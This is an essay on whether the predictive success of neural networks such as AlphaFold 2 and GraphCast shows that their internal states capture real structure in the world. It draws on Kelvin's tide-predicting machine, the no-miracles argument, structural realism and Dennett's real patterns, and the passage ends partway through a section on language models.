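# Does a successful AI model capture real structure? Prediction, inner mathematics and machine understanding

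## What it means for a model's mathematics to match the world

Artificial neural networks are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Scientists use them to predict the shapes of proteins, the weather and the motions of planets, often very accurately. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about whether this accuracy is evidence that the mathematics inside a network corresponds to how the world is organised, or only that it fits the data.

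According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a model may predict well because it has identified a real causal structure, because it has captured a stable correlation that nobody can explain, or because it relies on an accident of its training data. Correct predictions alone are not enough to tell which explanation applies.

The target of a model is the part of the world that people use the model to predict or describe. Modelling success means correct outputs about the target, checked against a standard independent of the model, such as a laboratory measurement. The structure of a system is the pattern of relations among its parts or states, regardless of what the parts are made of. For example, chess played with bottle caps has the same structure as chess played with ivory pieces.

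### How a trained network works

A network takes in a list of numbers and computes another list. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) describes the standard design, in which simple units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the sum. A common rule turns negative sums into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Under this rule, a unit with weights 2 and −1 that receives 3 and 4 computes 6 − 4 = 2 and passes on 2. If it receives 1 and 4, it computes 2 − 4 = −2 and passes on 0. The next layer does the same with these outputs, and so on to the last layer. Large networks have billions of weights.

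Training sets the weights. The program runs the network on an example with a known answer, and a formula called the loss measures how far off the output is. Backpropagation then works out which direction of change in each weight would reduce the loss, and the program moves all the weights a little that way. After many repetitions, the average loss becomes small over the training distribution, which is the range of cases the examples came from, together with how often each case occurs. In this basic procedure the loss depends only on the outputs, so two networks with different inner workings have the same loss if they give the same outputs.

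The numbers that a network computes between input and output are its internal states, or activations. People decide what the inputs and outputs stand for, such as a height in centimetres or a weight in kilograms, but as Duede points out, that decision does not give the units in between any meaning. Machine-learning papers often use "representation" for any activation pattern that contributes to the network's computation, while philosophers of science usually mean something that stands for a part of the target and can therefore be accurate or inaccurate. A network has representations in the machine-learning sense, but this does not settle whether its internal states are representations in the philosophers' sense.

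Researchers have two main tools for looking into it. A probe is a small separate model trained to read a chosen quantity off the internal states. An intervention is a deliberate change to an internal state, made to see whether the output changes as expected. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) illustrates both with a network that Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable, and did so as well as the best purpose-built systems of the time. The simplest possible probe, which reads a single number, could therefore recover something about the reviewer's mood. Radford and colleagues then fixed the unit's value while the network wrote text, which came out negative when the value was zero and positive when it was one.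 A later paper questioned how much the unit matters for the network's predictions, though Li and colleagues consider that paper's results unclear.

Any finite set of examples is compatible with infinitely many functions, which can differ beyond the training data. For example, three points on a straight line also lie on any number of wiggly curves. An inductive bias is a learning system's tendency to prefer some of these functions over others, and it can strongly affect what the model represents internally. In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) study functions of yes-or-no variables and a bias towards low degree, which roughly means a preference for formulas whose terms each combine only a few variables. They prove that, under mild assumptions, a model with this bias that is trained on many tasks at once recovers the hidden variables that generated its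 data. The result is sensitive to the network's architecture.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that produced the training data and those in which the model is later used. A low average loss over one range of cases does not guarantee a low loss over another. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that researchers often cannot use existing theory to predict the conditions under which a network will stay reliable. This is odd, because mathematics and code specify a network completely, and anyone with access can inspect every number in it.

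### Five claims, from weak to strong

When people say that a successful network "has captured" something about the world, they may mean any of these:

1. Prediction: the model predicts the target well.
2. Readability: someone can read facts about the target off its internal states.
3. Mirroring: relations among those states mirror relations in the target.
4. Use: the model uses that mirroring to produce its outputs.
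5. Understanding: the model understands the target.

Almost everyone agrees that many networks predict well, but people disagree about which further claims this success justifies and what other evidence each claim needs. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes networks as learning structured internal representations, not merely fitting data. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) stays much closer to the weakest claim, that networks predict well. It treats a deep network mathematically as a function with adjustable parameters, and objects to enthusiasts who confuse predictive performance with knowledge.

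A model can predict accurately without its inner mathematics matching the world. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts the tic-tac-toe board perfectly by looking up each sequence of moves in a stored table. They see no point in saying that this program has a model of the game.

A sufficiently elaborate probe could work out a fact by itself from whatever information the network passes along, so its success would reveal little about the network. Li and colleagues therefore require the probe to be simple, such as a weighted sum. Their condition compares two descriptions of the same situation. A person produces the first by looking at the situation directly. The second comes from feeding an observation of the situation to the network's early layers and applying the probe to their output. If the two descriptions agree, at least approximately, the internal states contain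 what Li and colleagues call a world model. However, the structure the probe finds may have been in the data all along. For example, counts of which words occur near which others contain a rough record of geography, so a probe that finds geography inside a language model may have found something that was there before training. The world model therefore counts as learned only if an equally simple probe fails on the input.

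A fact can also be readable from a network's internal numbers without affecting its output. Suppose half of those numbers contain a perfect description of the target, but the later layers take their input only from the other half. A probe would find the description, but erasing it would not change the output. Researchers use interventions like this erasure to detect such cases.

### Structure-preserving maps

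Li and colleagues require only that the target's current state be readable from the model. The usual notion of a world model also includes how the target's states change. Mirroring in this fuller sense can be defined exactly. Let m be a rule that assigns a model state to each target state. The rule is a structure-preserving map if, whenever state a leads to state b in the target, m(a) leads to m(b) in the model. If F is one step of the target and G is one step of the model, the condition is m(F(a)) = G(m(a)).

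A British traffic light has four states in a fixed order. We can model it with the numbers 0 to 3 and the rule "add one, and go from 3 back to 0".

| State of the light | Leads to | Number assigned by m | Leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | red and amber | 0 | 1 |
| red and amber | green | 1 | 2 |
| green | amber | 2 | 3 |
| amber | red | 3 | 0 |

Every row passes. If we swap two labels, so that green gets 1 and red-and-amber gets 2, anyone with the key can still tell from the number which lights are on. But the model no longer mirrors how the lights change, because red (0) leads to red-and-amber (2), while in the model 0 leads to 1.

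A map may also lump states together. If red and green are called "steady" and the other two states "changing", then steady always leads to changing and changing to steady. This two-state model preserves structure, though it discards most of what a driver wants to know. Lumping red with red-and-amber as "stop", and green with amber as "go", does not work, because "stop" leads sometimes to "stop" and sometimes to "go", so a model with only those two states has no single next step. At the extreme, a model with one state that leads to itself satisfies the definition for any target. So besides knowing that a structure-preserving map exists, we need to know how much detail it keeps and how freely the person who found it could choose it.

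The same four numbers model the seasons as well as they model the light. The map represents the order of the states, but not whether they are states of a light or seasons. Structural realists would expect roughly this much, since they hold that successful science gets relations right but not the nature of the things related.

### Kelvin's tide-predicting machine

All this is easier to see in a machine whose every part is in plain view. In 1872 and 1873 the instrument maker Alexander Légé built a device for predicting tides to a design by William Thomson, the physicist who later became Lord Kelvin. More than thirty such machines followed before digital computers replaced them in the 1960s. Woodworth (2020), in *Tide prediction machines at the Liverpool Tidal Institute*, explains the principle. The height of the tide at a port is very nearly a sum of simple waves:

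h(t) = h₁ cos(ω₁t − g₁) + h₂ cos(ω₂t − g₂) + …

Each wave has a speed ω, a size h and a lag g. In the machine, each wave has its own crank, which raises and lowers a pulley. A single cord, fixed at one end, runs over and under all the pulleys, so its free end moves with the sum of their motions. A pen attached to that end draws the tide. Thomson said in his 1882 lecture *Tides* that he could draw a year's curve in about twenty-five minutes.

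The speeds come from astronomy. In many parts of the world the largest wave is the Moon's, with a period of about 12 hours 25 minutes, half a lunar day. The Sun's main wave has a period of exactly 12 hours. Gear teeth reproduce these periods closely, though not perfectly, which is one reason operators usually had to reset the machine for each year.

The sizes and lags come instead from measurements at each port. At Liverpool the lunar wave has an amplitude of 3.13 metres and the solar wave 1.01 metres. When the two waves are in step, they add up to 4.14 metres; about a week later they oppose each other and leave 2.12 metres, which produces the fortnightly alternation of spring and neap tides. Staff at the Liverpool institute extracted the two amplitudes from the port's gauge record, normally a year of hourly readings, using a method close to a least-squares fit, rather than deriving them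 from the pull of the Moon and Sun. The operators then set these numbers on the machine by hand, and used the same wheels with different numbers for other ports.

Those fitted numbers stand in for all the physics of the water. Thomson told his audience that if the sea settled into the shape that the Moon and Sun pull it towards, the tide would be about 3 feet at most. Dover has a tide of 21 feet, and Portland, on the same coast, has hardly any. Thomson attributed this to inertia. In his account, the water in the English Channel swings from end to end as in a trough, high at Dover when it is low at Land's End, and the swing grows because its natural period is close to that of the tidal pull. No part of the machine represents the depth of the Channel, currents or inertia.

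The tide-predicting machine predicts well on most open coasts, though Arthur Doodson, who ran the Liverpool work, doubted that any number of wheels would be enough for estuaries. He put the error of two of the Liverpool machines at no more than 1.5 centimetres in height and one minute in time, but he was comparing them with arithmetic from the same fitted constants. To judge whether a machine models the tide successfully, in the sense that matters here, we have to compare its predictions with the sea.

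We can also read facts about the target from the machine. The angle of the lunar wheel gives the Moon's average position relative to the port, with one ambiguity. The wheel turns once in half a lunar day, so it stands at the same angle when the Moon is overhead and when it is on the far side of the Earth. Like "steady" and "changing", the angle groups different states together, but this is harmless because the main lunar tide is high in both cases.

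The psychologist Craik (1943) thought that Kelvin's tide-predicting machine mirrors the tide. In *The Nature of Explanation*, he defined a model as a physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. Kelvin's machine was one of his chief examples because it combines oscillations as the tide does, even though it looks nothing like a tide. Joho the Blog's *Predicting the tides based on purposefully false models* takes the opposite view, and jokes that Kelvin would presumably have included sea serpents if they had helped.

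The joke applies to the sizes and lags, which are set to whatever the gauge record requires, but not to the speeds. Suppose a harbour master has a perfect record of last year's tides and replays it 365 days later. The solar wave stays in step, because 12 hours divides evenly into 365 days. The lunar wave, whose period is more exactly 12.4206 hours, completes 705 cycles in that time with about three and a half hours left over. The replay therefore predicts a crest in the lunar wave when that wave is actually near its middle height. This lookup table fitted last year's data perfectly, better than the machine did, but it is badly wrong a year later. The machine keeps time because its wheels and the sky go through their states in the same order and in the same proportions. It mirrors the timing of the astronomical forces but not the moving water, so whether it mirrors its target depends on which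 of the two is named as the target.

The machine also passes the test of use. Setting the solar crank to zero nearly eliminates the swing between spring and neap tides from the curve, just as removing the Sun would nearly eliminate it from the sea. But no setting of the cranks can show the effect of a new dam across the bay. The dam would cause a distribution shift, so the old constants would no longer hold and the operators would have to wait for a new gauge record. Dutch engineers needed to know in advance how dams would alter the tides, so they built a different kind of analogue computer, in which components represented stretches of river.

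Few people would say that the machine understands tides, which is a little awkward for anyone who thinks that mirroring is enough for understanding. Craik proposed that thought works by the same kind of modelling, and *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats having an internal structure that approximately tracks a structure in the target as central to understanding. If that is right, either the machine understands tides a little or understanding requires something more than this tracking.

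The machine is in one respect a much easier case than a network, because its designers chose each wheel to represent a known wave. Training sets a network's weights without any such plan, so people have to find out afterwards what, if anything, the network's internal states correspond to.

### Realists and anti-realists

Philosophers have long had a similar debate about scientific theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Realism*, scientific realists hold that our best theories are true or approximately true, including their claims about things nobody can perceive unaided, such as protons. Many rely on the no-miracles argument, that these theories would succeed only by a miracle if they were far from the truth.

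Anti-realists reject some part of realism, and many deny that a theory's success justifies belief in anything unobservable. In the best-known modern version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Bas van Fraassen, science aims at theories that are true about observable things, and one can accept such a theory while staying agnostic about its claims about unobservable things.

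## The view that success needs accurate representation to explain it

Hilary Putnam gave the no-miracles argument its best-known form in 1975. Physicists who calculate with electrons, for example, keep getting the right answers, which would be very strange if nothing like electrons existed. Many people react to AI in a similar way, thinking that if a network can predict the shape of a protein that was not in its training data, it must have got something right about proteins.

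### The base-rate objection

In terms of probability, the argument has two premises. The first is that P(success | true), the probability that a true theory succeeds, is high. The second is that P(success | false), the probability that a false theory succeeds, is low. Realists conclude that P(true | success), the probability that a successful theory is true, is high. Howson (2013), in *Exhuming the no-miracles argument*, objects that this inference commits the base-rate fallacy.

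*On No Miracles and the Base Rate Fallacy* illustrates the mistake with a medical test that gives the right answer for 95% of people who have a disease and 95% of those who do not. When asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive has the disease, people most often say 95%. But if only one person in a thousand has it, the right answer is under 2%, because out of 100,000 people, 95 of the 100 who are ill test positive, and so do 4,995 of the 99,900 who are healthy.

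In the same way, false theories may be so common that most successful theories are false, even though each false theory had little chance of success. Realists cannot simply assume that true theories are common, because anti-realists deny this.

*The No-Miracles Argument Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Neglect Fallacy* (2022) replies that people commit this fallacy only when they ignore a base rate they have access to, and that nobody has access to the proportion of theories that are true. This may clear realists of the fallacy, but it does not establish their conclusion. Similarly, a doctor who does not know how common a disease is cannot say how likely a patient with a positive test is to have it.

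### Counting the successes in a field

Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann proposed a repair in 2018. We cannot count the true theories in a field, but the number of successful ones, which we can count, limits how many can be true. They think Putnam had something like this in mind, since he wrote about the success of science in general rather than the success of one theory. In 2024 Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel adapted the repair to AI systems that scientists use for prediction. They replaced "true" with "accurate" because a network is not the sort of thing that can be true.

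Let h be the success rate of accurate systems, l the success rate of inaccurate ones, and r the success rate of all systems together. If p is the share of systems that are accurate, then

r = h·p + l·(1 − p), and so p = (r − l) / (h − l).

By Bayes's theorem, the share of successful systems that are accurate is h·p / r, where h is the success rate of accurate systems, p is the share of all systems that are accurate, and r is the overall success rate. Rowbottom and colleagues illustrate the argument with h = 0.9, r = 0.3 and a success rate for inaccurate systems of l = 0.1. This gives p = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so a quarter of all systems are accurate. Among the successful ones, the share is 0.9 × 0.25 / 0.3 = 0.75, so the argument can work even when success is uncommon.

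Other numbers give less comfortable results. The table applies the formula to an imaginary field of 1,600 systems, with h = 0.9 throughout.

| Success rate of inaccurate systems (l) | Success rate overall (r) | Accurate systems | Accurate and successful | Inaccurate but successful | Share of successful systems that are accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 400 | 360 | 120 | 75% |
| 10% | 15% | 100 | 90 | 150 | 37.5% |
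| 30% | 45% | 400 | 360 | 360 | 50% |

The dispute is mostly about l. Few people doubt that an accurate system will usually succeed, and we can at least try to count r. But measuring l directly would require a collection of systems already known to be inaccurate. The result is also very sensitive to l. With h at 0.9 and r at 0.3, raising l from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the share from 75% to about 43%, and raising it to 0.3 cuts the share to zero. Dawid and Hartmann's calculation gives the rule of thumb that, when l is small, a successful system is more likely accurate than not if success is at least about twice as common in the whole field as among inaccurate systems.

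Even r, the success rate, depends on which systems we count. Engineers try many designs and publish the ones that work, so r is much higher among published systems than among all trained systems. Dawid and Hartmann discuss a similar problem with theories that their own inventors find unpromising. Including these theories lowers r, but it also lowers l, because nearly all of them are false and fail. So the choice of what to count may matter less than it seems. Rowbottom and colleagues do not try to estimate h or l for AI.

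They claim only that the argument about AI is as good as Putnam's argument about theories. They acknowledge that someone who finds it absurd to credit a network with accurate representations can take the parallel as a reason to give up Putnam's argument too.

### Whether a network can be accurate about anything

For the parallel to hold, a network has to contain something that can be accurate. Theories consist of statements, which can be true, but a network contains only numbers. Rowbottom and colleagues answer that truth is only one kind of accuracy. A map isn't a statement, but it can correctly show that the Nile is 4,100 miles long. Accuracy also comes in degrees. A pendulum with friction and a driving force is a better model of a grandfather clock than a simple pendulum is, but the simple pendulum is quite accurate if its target is only how length, gravity and the time of a swing are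 related.

Explaining representation without intentions is a harder problem. The philosopher Ronald Giere argued that similarity alone does not make a model represent something. Any two things are similar in some respect, and similarity runs both ways, but a city does not represent its map. Giere therefore included the scientist in his account, as the one who intends the model to stand for the target in certain respects. A network has no such intentions, and nobody decided what its inner units should stand for.

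Rowbottom and colleagues reply that a representation has to be about something, but nobody has to intend it to be. Psychologists say that brain states represent edges or faces, although nobody assigned those meanings. The leading philosophical theories explain what a state is about by what causes it, how it relates to other states, or what evolution or learning selected it to do. All three kinds of explanation could apply to a network. Kieval (2026), however, argues in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that when scientists apply a general-purpose network with hardly any theory behind its design, they skip the interpretive work that makes a model represent its target. Less demanding accounts of representation might count such networks as representing their targets, but he thinks those accounts risk becoming trivial.

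Another difficulty is that nobody can point to a theory inside a network. Rowbottom and colleagues address this with the discovery of Neptune. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and astronomers found it near there. He used Newton's law of gravitation, but also estimates of the planets' masses, a simplified model that treated the bodies in the solar system as points, and many approximations. He also relied on the Titius–Bode law, a supposed pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun, which put the new planet about twice as far out as Uranus, although Neptune is only about one and a half times as far.

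Even in ordinary science, they argue, a successful prediction supports the whole apparatus on balance rather than a single theory. Similarly, a network's success can support, on balance, everything in it that turns inputs into outputs. This conclusion is easier to defend but less specific. Le Verrier's prediction succeeded although one of the assumptions behind it was false, so we could not tell from a network's success which parts of it are accurate.

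### AlphaFold 2

Rowbottom and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. It folds into a particular shape, which strongly affects what it can do. Every two years, research groups compete to predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured. In the fourteenth round, AlphaFold 2's median error for the backbone of the chain was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The runner-up's was 2.8 ångströms.

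The program starts from a protein's amino acid sequence, finds related proteins in databases and lines up their sequences with it. The alignment contains clues about the protein's shape. If two positions touch in the folded protein, a mutation at one often goes with a mutation at the other, so that the two still fit together. The program can also use the measured shapes of similar proteins as templates.

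The Evoformer, a part of the network, then works on two tables of numbers. One describes the positions along the chain. The other has an entry for every pair of positions, with information about how the two lie relative to each other. The network repeatedly updates each table using the other. The designers also built in some geometry. If position A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C can be at most 11 apart, so the network adjusts the entry for each pair using the entries that link both positions to a third. Another part of the network then turns the tables into coordinates for the backbone and side chains and refines them step by step. Most of the training data came from the Protein Data Bank, an archive of measured shapes.

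Rowbottom and colleagues think that the Evoformer represents which parts of the protein are in contact. A scientist could use its output alone to narrow down the possible shapes. If this output were systematically wrong, for example because it described shapes that break the rules of geometry, the final predictions would probably be bad too. So they find it natural to think that h is high and l is low for a system like this. They suspect that AlphaFold 2 also contains many statistical laws about how pieces of structure fit together, but the network is too opaque for anyone to check this easily. The no-miracles argument gives a reason to believe that the network contains an accurate representation, but it doesn't show what that representation looks like.

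There is a strong case that AlphaFold 2 represents contacts and coordinates, though this is partly because its output is itself a shape and its designers gave the network a place to store facts about pairs. The pair table resembles the lunar wheel in Kelvin's tide-predicting machine. It is much less clear whether anything in AlphaFold 2 corresponds to the forces that make a chain fold. A system could predict finished shapes from related sequences without modelling the process of folding, just as Kelvin's machine predicted the timing of the tide without modelling the water. We therefore can't tell from its accurate predictions of finished shapes whether AlphaFold 2 models folding.

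Rowbottom and colleagues also say that AlphaFold 2's accuracy would explain its success even if the system had suddenly appeared on DeepMind's servers without any training. This conflicts with one of the three kinds of theory they rely on, which holds that a state is about something only because evolution or learning selected it for a job. On that kind of theory, a system without a history has no states that are about anything. Swampman, an exact copy of the philosopher Donald Davidson that lightning creates by accident in a swamp, raises the same problem. An accidental AlphaFold would predict just as well as the real one, so on theories of this kind, aboutness cannot explain the predictions.

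### Quasi-representations and GraphCast

The talk *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?* revisits the earlier argument about AI, raises two doubts about whether it is as plausible as the traditional one, and proposes a replacement. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026) set out this replacement in *Explaining AI's successes*. They now infer only that a successful network contains quasi-representations, things that would be representations if they were about something.

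To adapt an example of Putnam's, imagine an ant whose trail in the sand happens to match the street plan of Venice. The trail is not about Venice, but a tourist could use a photograph of it to find the station, because the lines match the streets. That match explains the tourist's success, however the trail was made. Likewise, if AlphaFold had come about by accident, its history would not matter to the explanation of its success.

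The new conclusion is weaker than the old one, so it is at least as probable. The last row of the table shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that 400 of the 1,200 "inaccurate" systems there match the target without being about it, like the ant's trail, and that 320 of these 400 succeed. If we require only a match, these 400 are grouped with the accurate systems. Now 800 systems match the target and 680 of them succeed, while 800 do not match it and only 40 succeed. The chance that a successful system matches its target is therefore 680/720, or 94%, compared with a 50% chance that it is accurate in the old sense.

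Another advantage of quasi-representations, according to Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel, is that people on several sides of the realism debate can accept them. These include selective realists, who believe only certain parts of successful theories, and even anti-realists. This makes the argument easier to accept, but it also means someone can accept it and still believe nothing about unobservable things.

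Their example is GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind published in 2023. It takes in the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, including temperature, wind and humidity at many heights above more than a million points on the globe, and computes the state six hours ahead. It then feeds each result back in to compute the next, and forty steps make a ten-day forecast. At each step, the network first transfers the numbers from the grid to a coarser mesh of points that covers the Earth. Over several rounds, it updates the numbers at each mesh point using those at other points, some nearby and some thousands of kilometres away, and then transfers the results back to the grid.

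GraphCast learned from ERA5, a detailed reconstruction of past weather, according to RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists. It does not contain the equations of fluid motion that ordinary weather models solve. AI World's *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (2026) reports that GraphCast still beat the best operational forecasting system on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute.

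If quasi-representations explain this success, some of GraphCast's internal states should match features of the weather, perhaps the rotation of a storm, and change as those features change. Forecasters can check for such a match fairly directly in a physics-based model. Scientific American's *AI Weather Forecasting Can’t Replace Humans—Yet* reports that the European model correctly predicted that Hurricane Sandy would swerve into the US coast, while the main American model did not. Forecasters examined both models and found that the European one represented the storm's spin better. They cannot readily trace a GraphCast forecast back through its tens of millions of parameters, so the case that GraphCast represents such features has to rest on the no-miracles argument instead of inspection.

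Any match between a model and real structure is probably patchy. GraphCast and other models of its generation reproduce smaller weather systems poorly, and their forecasts are less physically consistent than those of physics-based models. This does not refute the argument, which requires only a good match overall, but a good score doesn't establish that a model has learned a full physical theory.

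An obvious objection to quasi-representations is that they are too easy to find. Someone with enough freedom to choose which internal state corresponds to which state of the target could match GraphCast to the stock market. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel defend their argument against this charge of triviality, and against the complaint that they have not specified the notion fully enough. A quasi-representation is supposed to explain why a model's predictions are correct, and this requirement already rules out the most trivial matches. A contrived match between GraphCast and the stock market would exist whether GraphCast's forecasts were good or bad, so it explains nothing about them.

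Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, suggest a more definite reading. They take quasi-representations to be close to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called real patterns, which are regularities that allow a shorter description of the data than listing every item. For example, describing a picture of 900 black or white dots one dot at a time takes 900 bits, but if the dots form five evenly spaced bars, a few numbers are enough. On this reading, a bare lookup table has no quasi-representations because it lists every item, so the charge of triviality is much weaker. But the conclusion is then only that a successful network has found regularities in its data, and Pizzochero and Ratti point out that some of these may come from the measuring equipment rather than the target.

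### Does training already explain the success?

Van Fraassen answered Putnam differently. He argued that scientists drop theories that fail, so the theories that survive are successful and there is no miracle left to explain. The same idea seems to apply even better to machine learning, because training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit. Pizzochero and Ratti raise this kind of objection, arguing that if training selected a model because it handles certain patterns correctly, the selection explains why the model succeeds where those patterns recur.

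Rowbottom and colleagues reply with a comparison from the philosopher Jarrett Leplin. Strict entry rules explain why the finalists at Wimbledon are so good as a group, but not why a particular finalist is good. Things like the player's technique, fitness and judgement explain that, and they also explain how the player got through the earlier rounds. Likewise, the training process explains how DeepMind came to have a good model, but the question was why this model, with the weights it now has, gives correct answers.

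The reply has some force, as Kelvin's machine and the harbour master's replayed record show. Both fit last year's gauge readings, but only the machine still works a year later. People chose both because they fitted the data, so that cannot explain the difference. The machine still works because its wheels turn at the right speeds.

Still, Leplin's point shows only that a successful model has some property that explains its success, which need not be accuracy about the target. The replay succeeds on last year's data because it contains the answers. Other models succeed on new cases because a correlation they depend on happens to continue. Similarly, a tennis player may reach the final because her game suits grass, then lose in the first round on clay.

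Models like these all raise l, by an amount that depends on the test. Suppose that a quarter of the systems in a field are accurate. If 90% of the accurate systems and half of the inaccurate ones pass an easy test, made up of cases much like the training data, a system that passes has only a 37.5% probability of being accurate. If a test under changed conditions is harder for both groups, so that 70% of the accurate systems and 5% of the inaccurate ones pass, passing it raises the probability to 82%. Pizzochero and Ratti agree that a no-miracles argument for AI should rest on tests of the second sort, although they doubt that even these successes are surprising enough to support realism.

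## The view that successful models capture relations, not things

Even if a network's success shows that it is accurate in some way, we would still want to know which parts of it are accurate, and about what. Structural realists hold that a successful scientific theory gets the relations between things right, even if it is badly wrong about the things themselves. Some philosophers and AI researchers now apply this answer to networks.

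### Fresnel's equations

In the early 1820s the French physicist Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a surface such as glass reflects. He believed that light was a vibration in the ether, an elastic solid that supposedly filled all of space. Let i be the angle between the incoming ray and the perpendicular to the glass, and r the angle between that perpendicular and the light that carries on into the glass. Some of the light vibrates in the plane that contains these rays, and some vibrates at right angles to it. For each kind, Fresnel's equations give the height of the reflected wave as a fraction of the incoming one (leaving out plus and minus signs):

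in the plane: tan(i − r) / tan(i + r)

at right angles to it: sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)

The square of the fraction is the share of light the glass reflects. For ordinary glass and light arriving at 56.3°, r is 33.7°. The two angles add up to 90°, where the tangent is infinite, so the glass reflects none of the light that vibrates in the plane. It reflects about 15% of the light that vibrates at right angles to the plane, so a photographer can remove a reflection from a shop window with a polarising filter that blocks this light.

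In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell explained light as a wave in the electromagnetic field, and physicists eventually abandoned the idea of the ether. Fresnel's equations follow from Maxwell's theory too. The height of the wave now represents the strength of an electric field instead of how far the ether moves, but the equations give the same fractions.

Henri Poincaré discussed this case in *Science and Hypothesis* and concluded that the true relations between things are "the only reality we can attain". *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism* (Frigg and Votsis, 2011) quotes the passage at length. In 1989 the philosopher John Worrall revived the idea to reconcile the no-miracles argument with the argument that today's theories will probably be abandoned, as many successful theories were before them. He argued that Fresnel's success was no miracle, because he had the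 structure of light right, and that the record of abandoned theories casts doubt only on what theories imply about the nature of things.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) gives a similar example from chemistry. Chemists once thought that a burning material gives off a substance called phlogiston. Lavoisier replaced this with the theory that the material takes up oxygen. Both theories treat burning and breathing as the same kind of process, and smelting a metal from its ore as the reverse.

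Critics reply that the Fresnel case is unusual. More often, a new theory reproduces the old equations only approximately and under special conditions, as relativity reproduces Newton's equations at low speeds. Worrall accepts this and thinks approximate agreement is enough. Michael Redhead, who is sympathetic to structural realism, worries that some of these changes are too large to count as continuity. In quantum mechanics, for example, the result of multiplying position and momentum depends on their order, which it does not in Newton's mechanics.

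Stathis Psillos objects that bare equations predict nothing until someone adds that i and r are angles and that the result relates to brightness. Structural realists mostly agree. They keep the ordinary meaning of everything observable and are agnostic only about the rest.

That arrangement closely resembles how people use a network, where only the inputs and outputs have an agreed meaning. Votsis has argued that predictions never need more than mathematics and an interpretation of what we can observe, so successful predictions cannot support claims about more than structure. A network has hardly anything else for them to support. But Worrall's evidence was that the equations survived into a better theory, whereas engineers often train a new network without reusing the old one's weights. The nearest equivalent to that survival would be similar internal states in networks trained separately.

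### Only structure known, or only structure there

Worrall's claim is usually taken to be about knowledge: things have natures, but science reveals only their relations. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) illustrates this with an example from Moritz Schlick. If a surgeon swapped your optic and auditory nerves, you would hear light and see sound, but with enough intelligence you would still discover the same laws of nature as everyone else.

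James Ladyman and Steven French make a bolder claim, that structure is all there is, or at least that it is more fundamental than things. Their reasons come partly from quantum physics. Two electrons in the lowest orbit of an atom can have all the same properties, and we can tell that there are two only from a relation between them, that their spins are opposite. In terms of chess played with bottle caps, Worrall's position is that we know the rules but can't find out what the pieces are made of, while the most radical version of Ladyman and French's position is that the pieces aren't made of anything.

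Many philosophers find this hard to make sense of because relations seem to need things to relate, an objection Chakravartty has pressed. One reply is that those things turn out to be structures themselves when we look more closely. The dispute matters less for networks than for physics, since nobody doubts that the amino acids in AlphaFold 2's contacts exist. We need only the claim about knowledge to ask whether a network has captured how the amino acids are related.

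### Dennett's real patterns

People see faces in clouds, so we need a test for whether a structure is really there. In his 1991 paper *Real Patterns*, Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than the full list, even if nobody has found that description. He printed a picture of five bars, made of 900 dots, six times with different amounts of noise, from almost clean to apparently random.

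We can describe a noisy version by stating the rule for the bars and then listing the dots that break it. Suppose the rule takes 50 bits. If a share q of the dots break it at random, the shortest list of exceptions takes on average 900 × H(q) bits, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). The total, 50 + 900 × H(q), has to be less than the 900 bits of the full list.

| Dots that break the rule | Bits for the rule and the exceptions |
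|---|---|
| 1% | 123 |
| 10% | 472 |
| 25% | 780 |
| 33% | 873 |
| 50% | 950 |

By this test, the bars are real even when a third of the dots are wrong. When half are wrong, the bars are no longer real, even though someone originally drew them. Dennett also allowed that two people can reasonably pick out different patterns in the same dots. One may prefer a simple rule with many exceptions, and the other a complicated rule with few. Both patterns are real if both descriptions are shorter than a list of the dots.

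A trained network can be a description of this kind. Ladyman and Nefdt mention Llama 2 in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?* This language model has 70 billion weights and learned from 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At 16 bits each, the weights take up about 1.1 trillion bits. The model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so listing the text takes about 15 bits per token, or 30 trillion bits in all. The network doesn't reproduce the text unaided, so the description also needs corrections, which take log₂(1/p) bits for a token to which the network gave probability p. If the average were 3 bits per token, the corrections would take 6 trillion bits and the whole description about 7 trillion, less than a quarter of the list.

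If we trained the same network on a single novel, it would fail the test badly, because the novel takes only a few million bits to list. The regularities of English in the novel would still be real, but this network would not be evidence of them. Even when a network passes, the bit count applies to the network as a whole, so it shows that the data contain a pattern but not which internal states, if any, correspond to which parts of that pattern.

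### Language models between Ptolemy and Kepler

Nefdt (2023), in *Real patterns and the structure of language*, asked whether language models uncover the hidden structure of language or only associations that help with prediction. Ladyman and Nefdt's answer relies on what they call modal structure, roughly facts about what could, must or would happen, as opposed to what has happened. They use the term for causes, laws and mechanisms, but also for plain statistical regularities that still hold in new cases.

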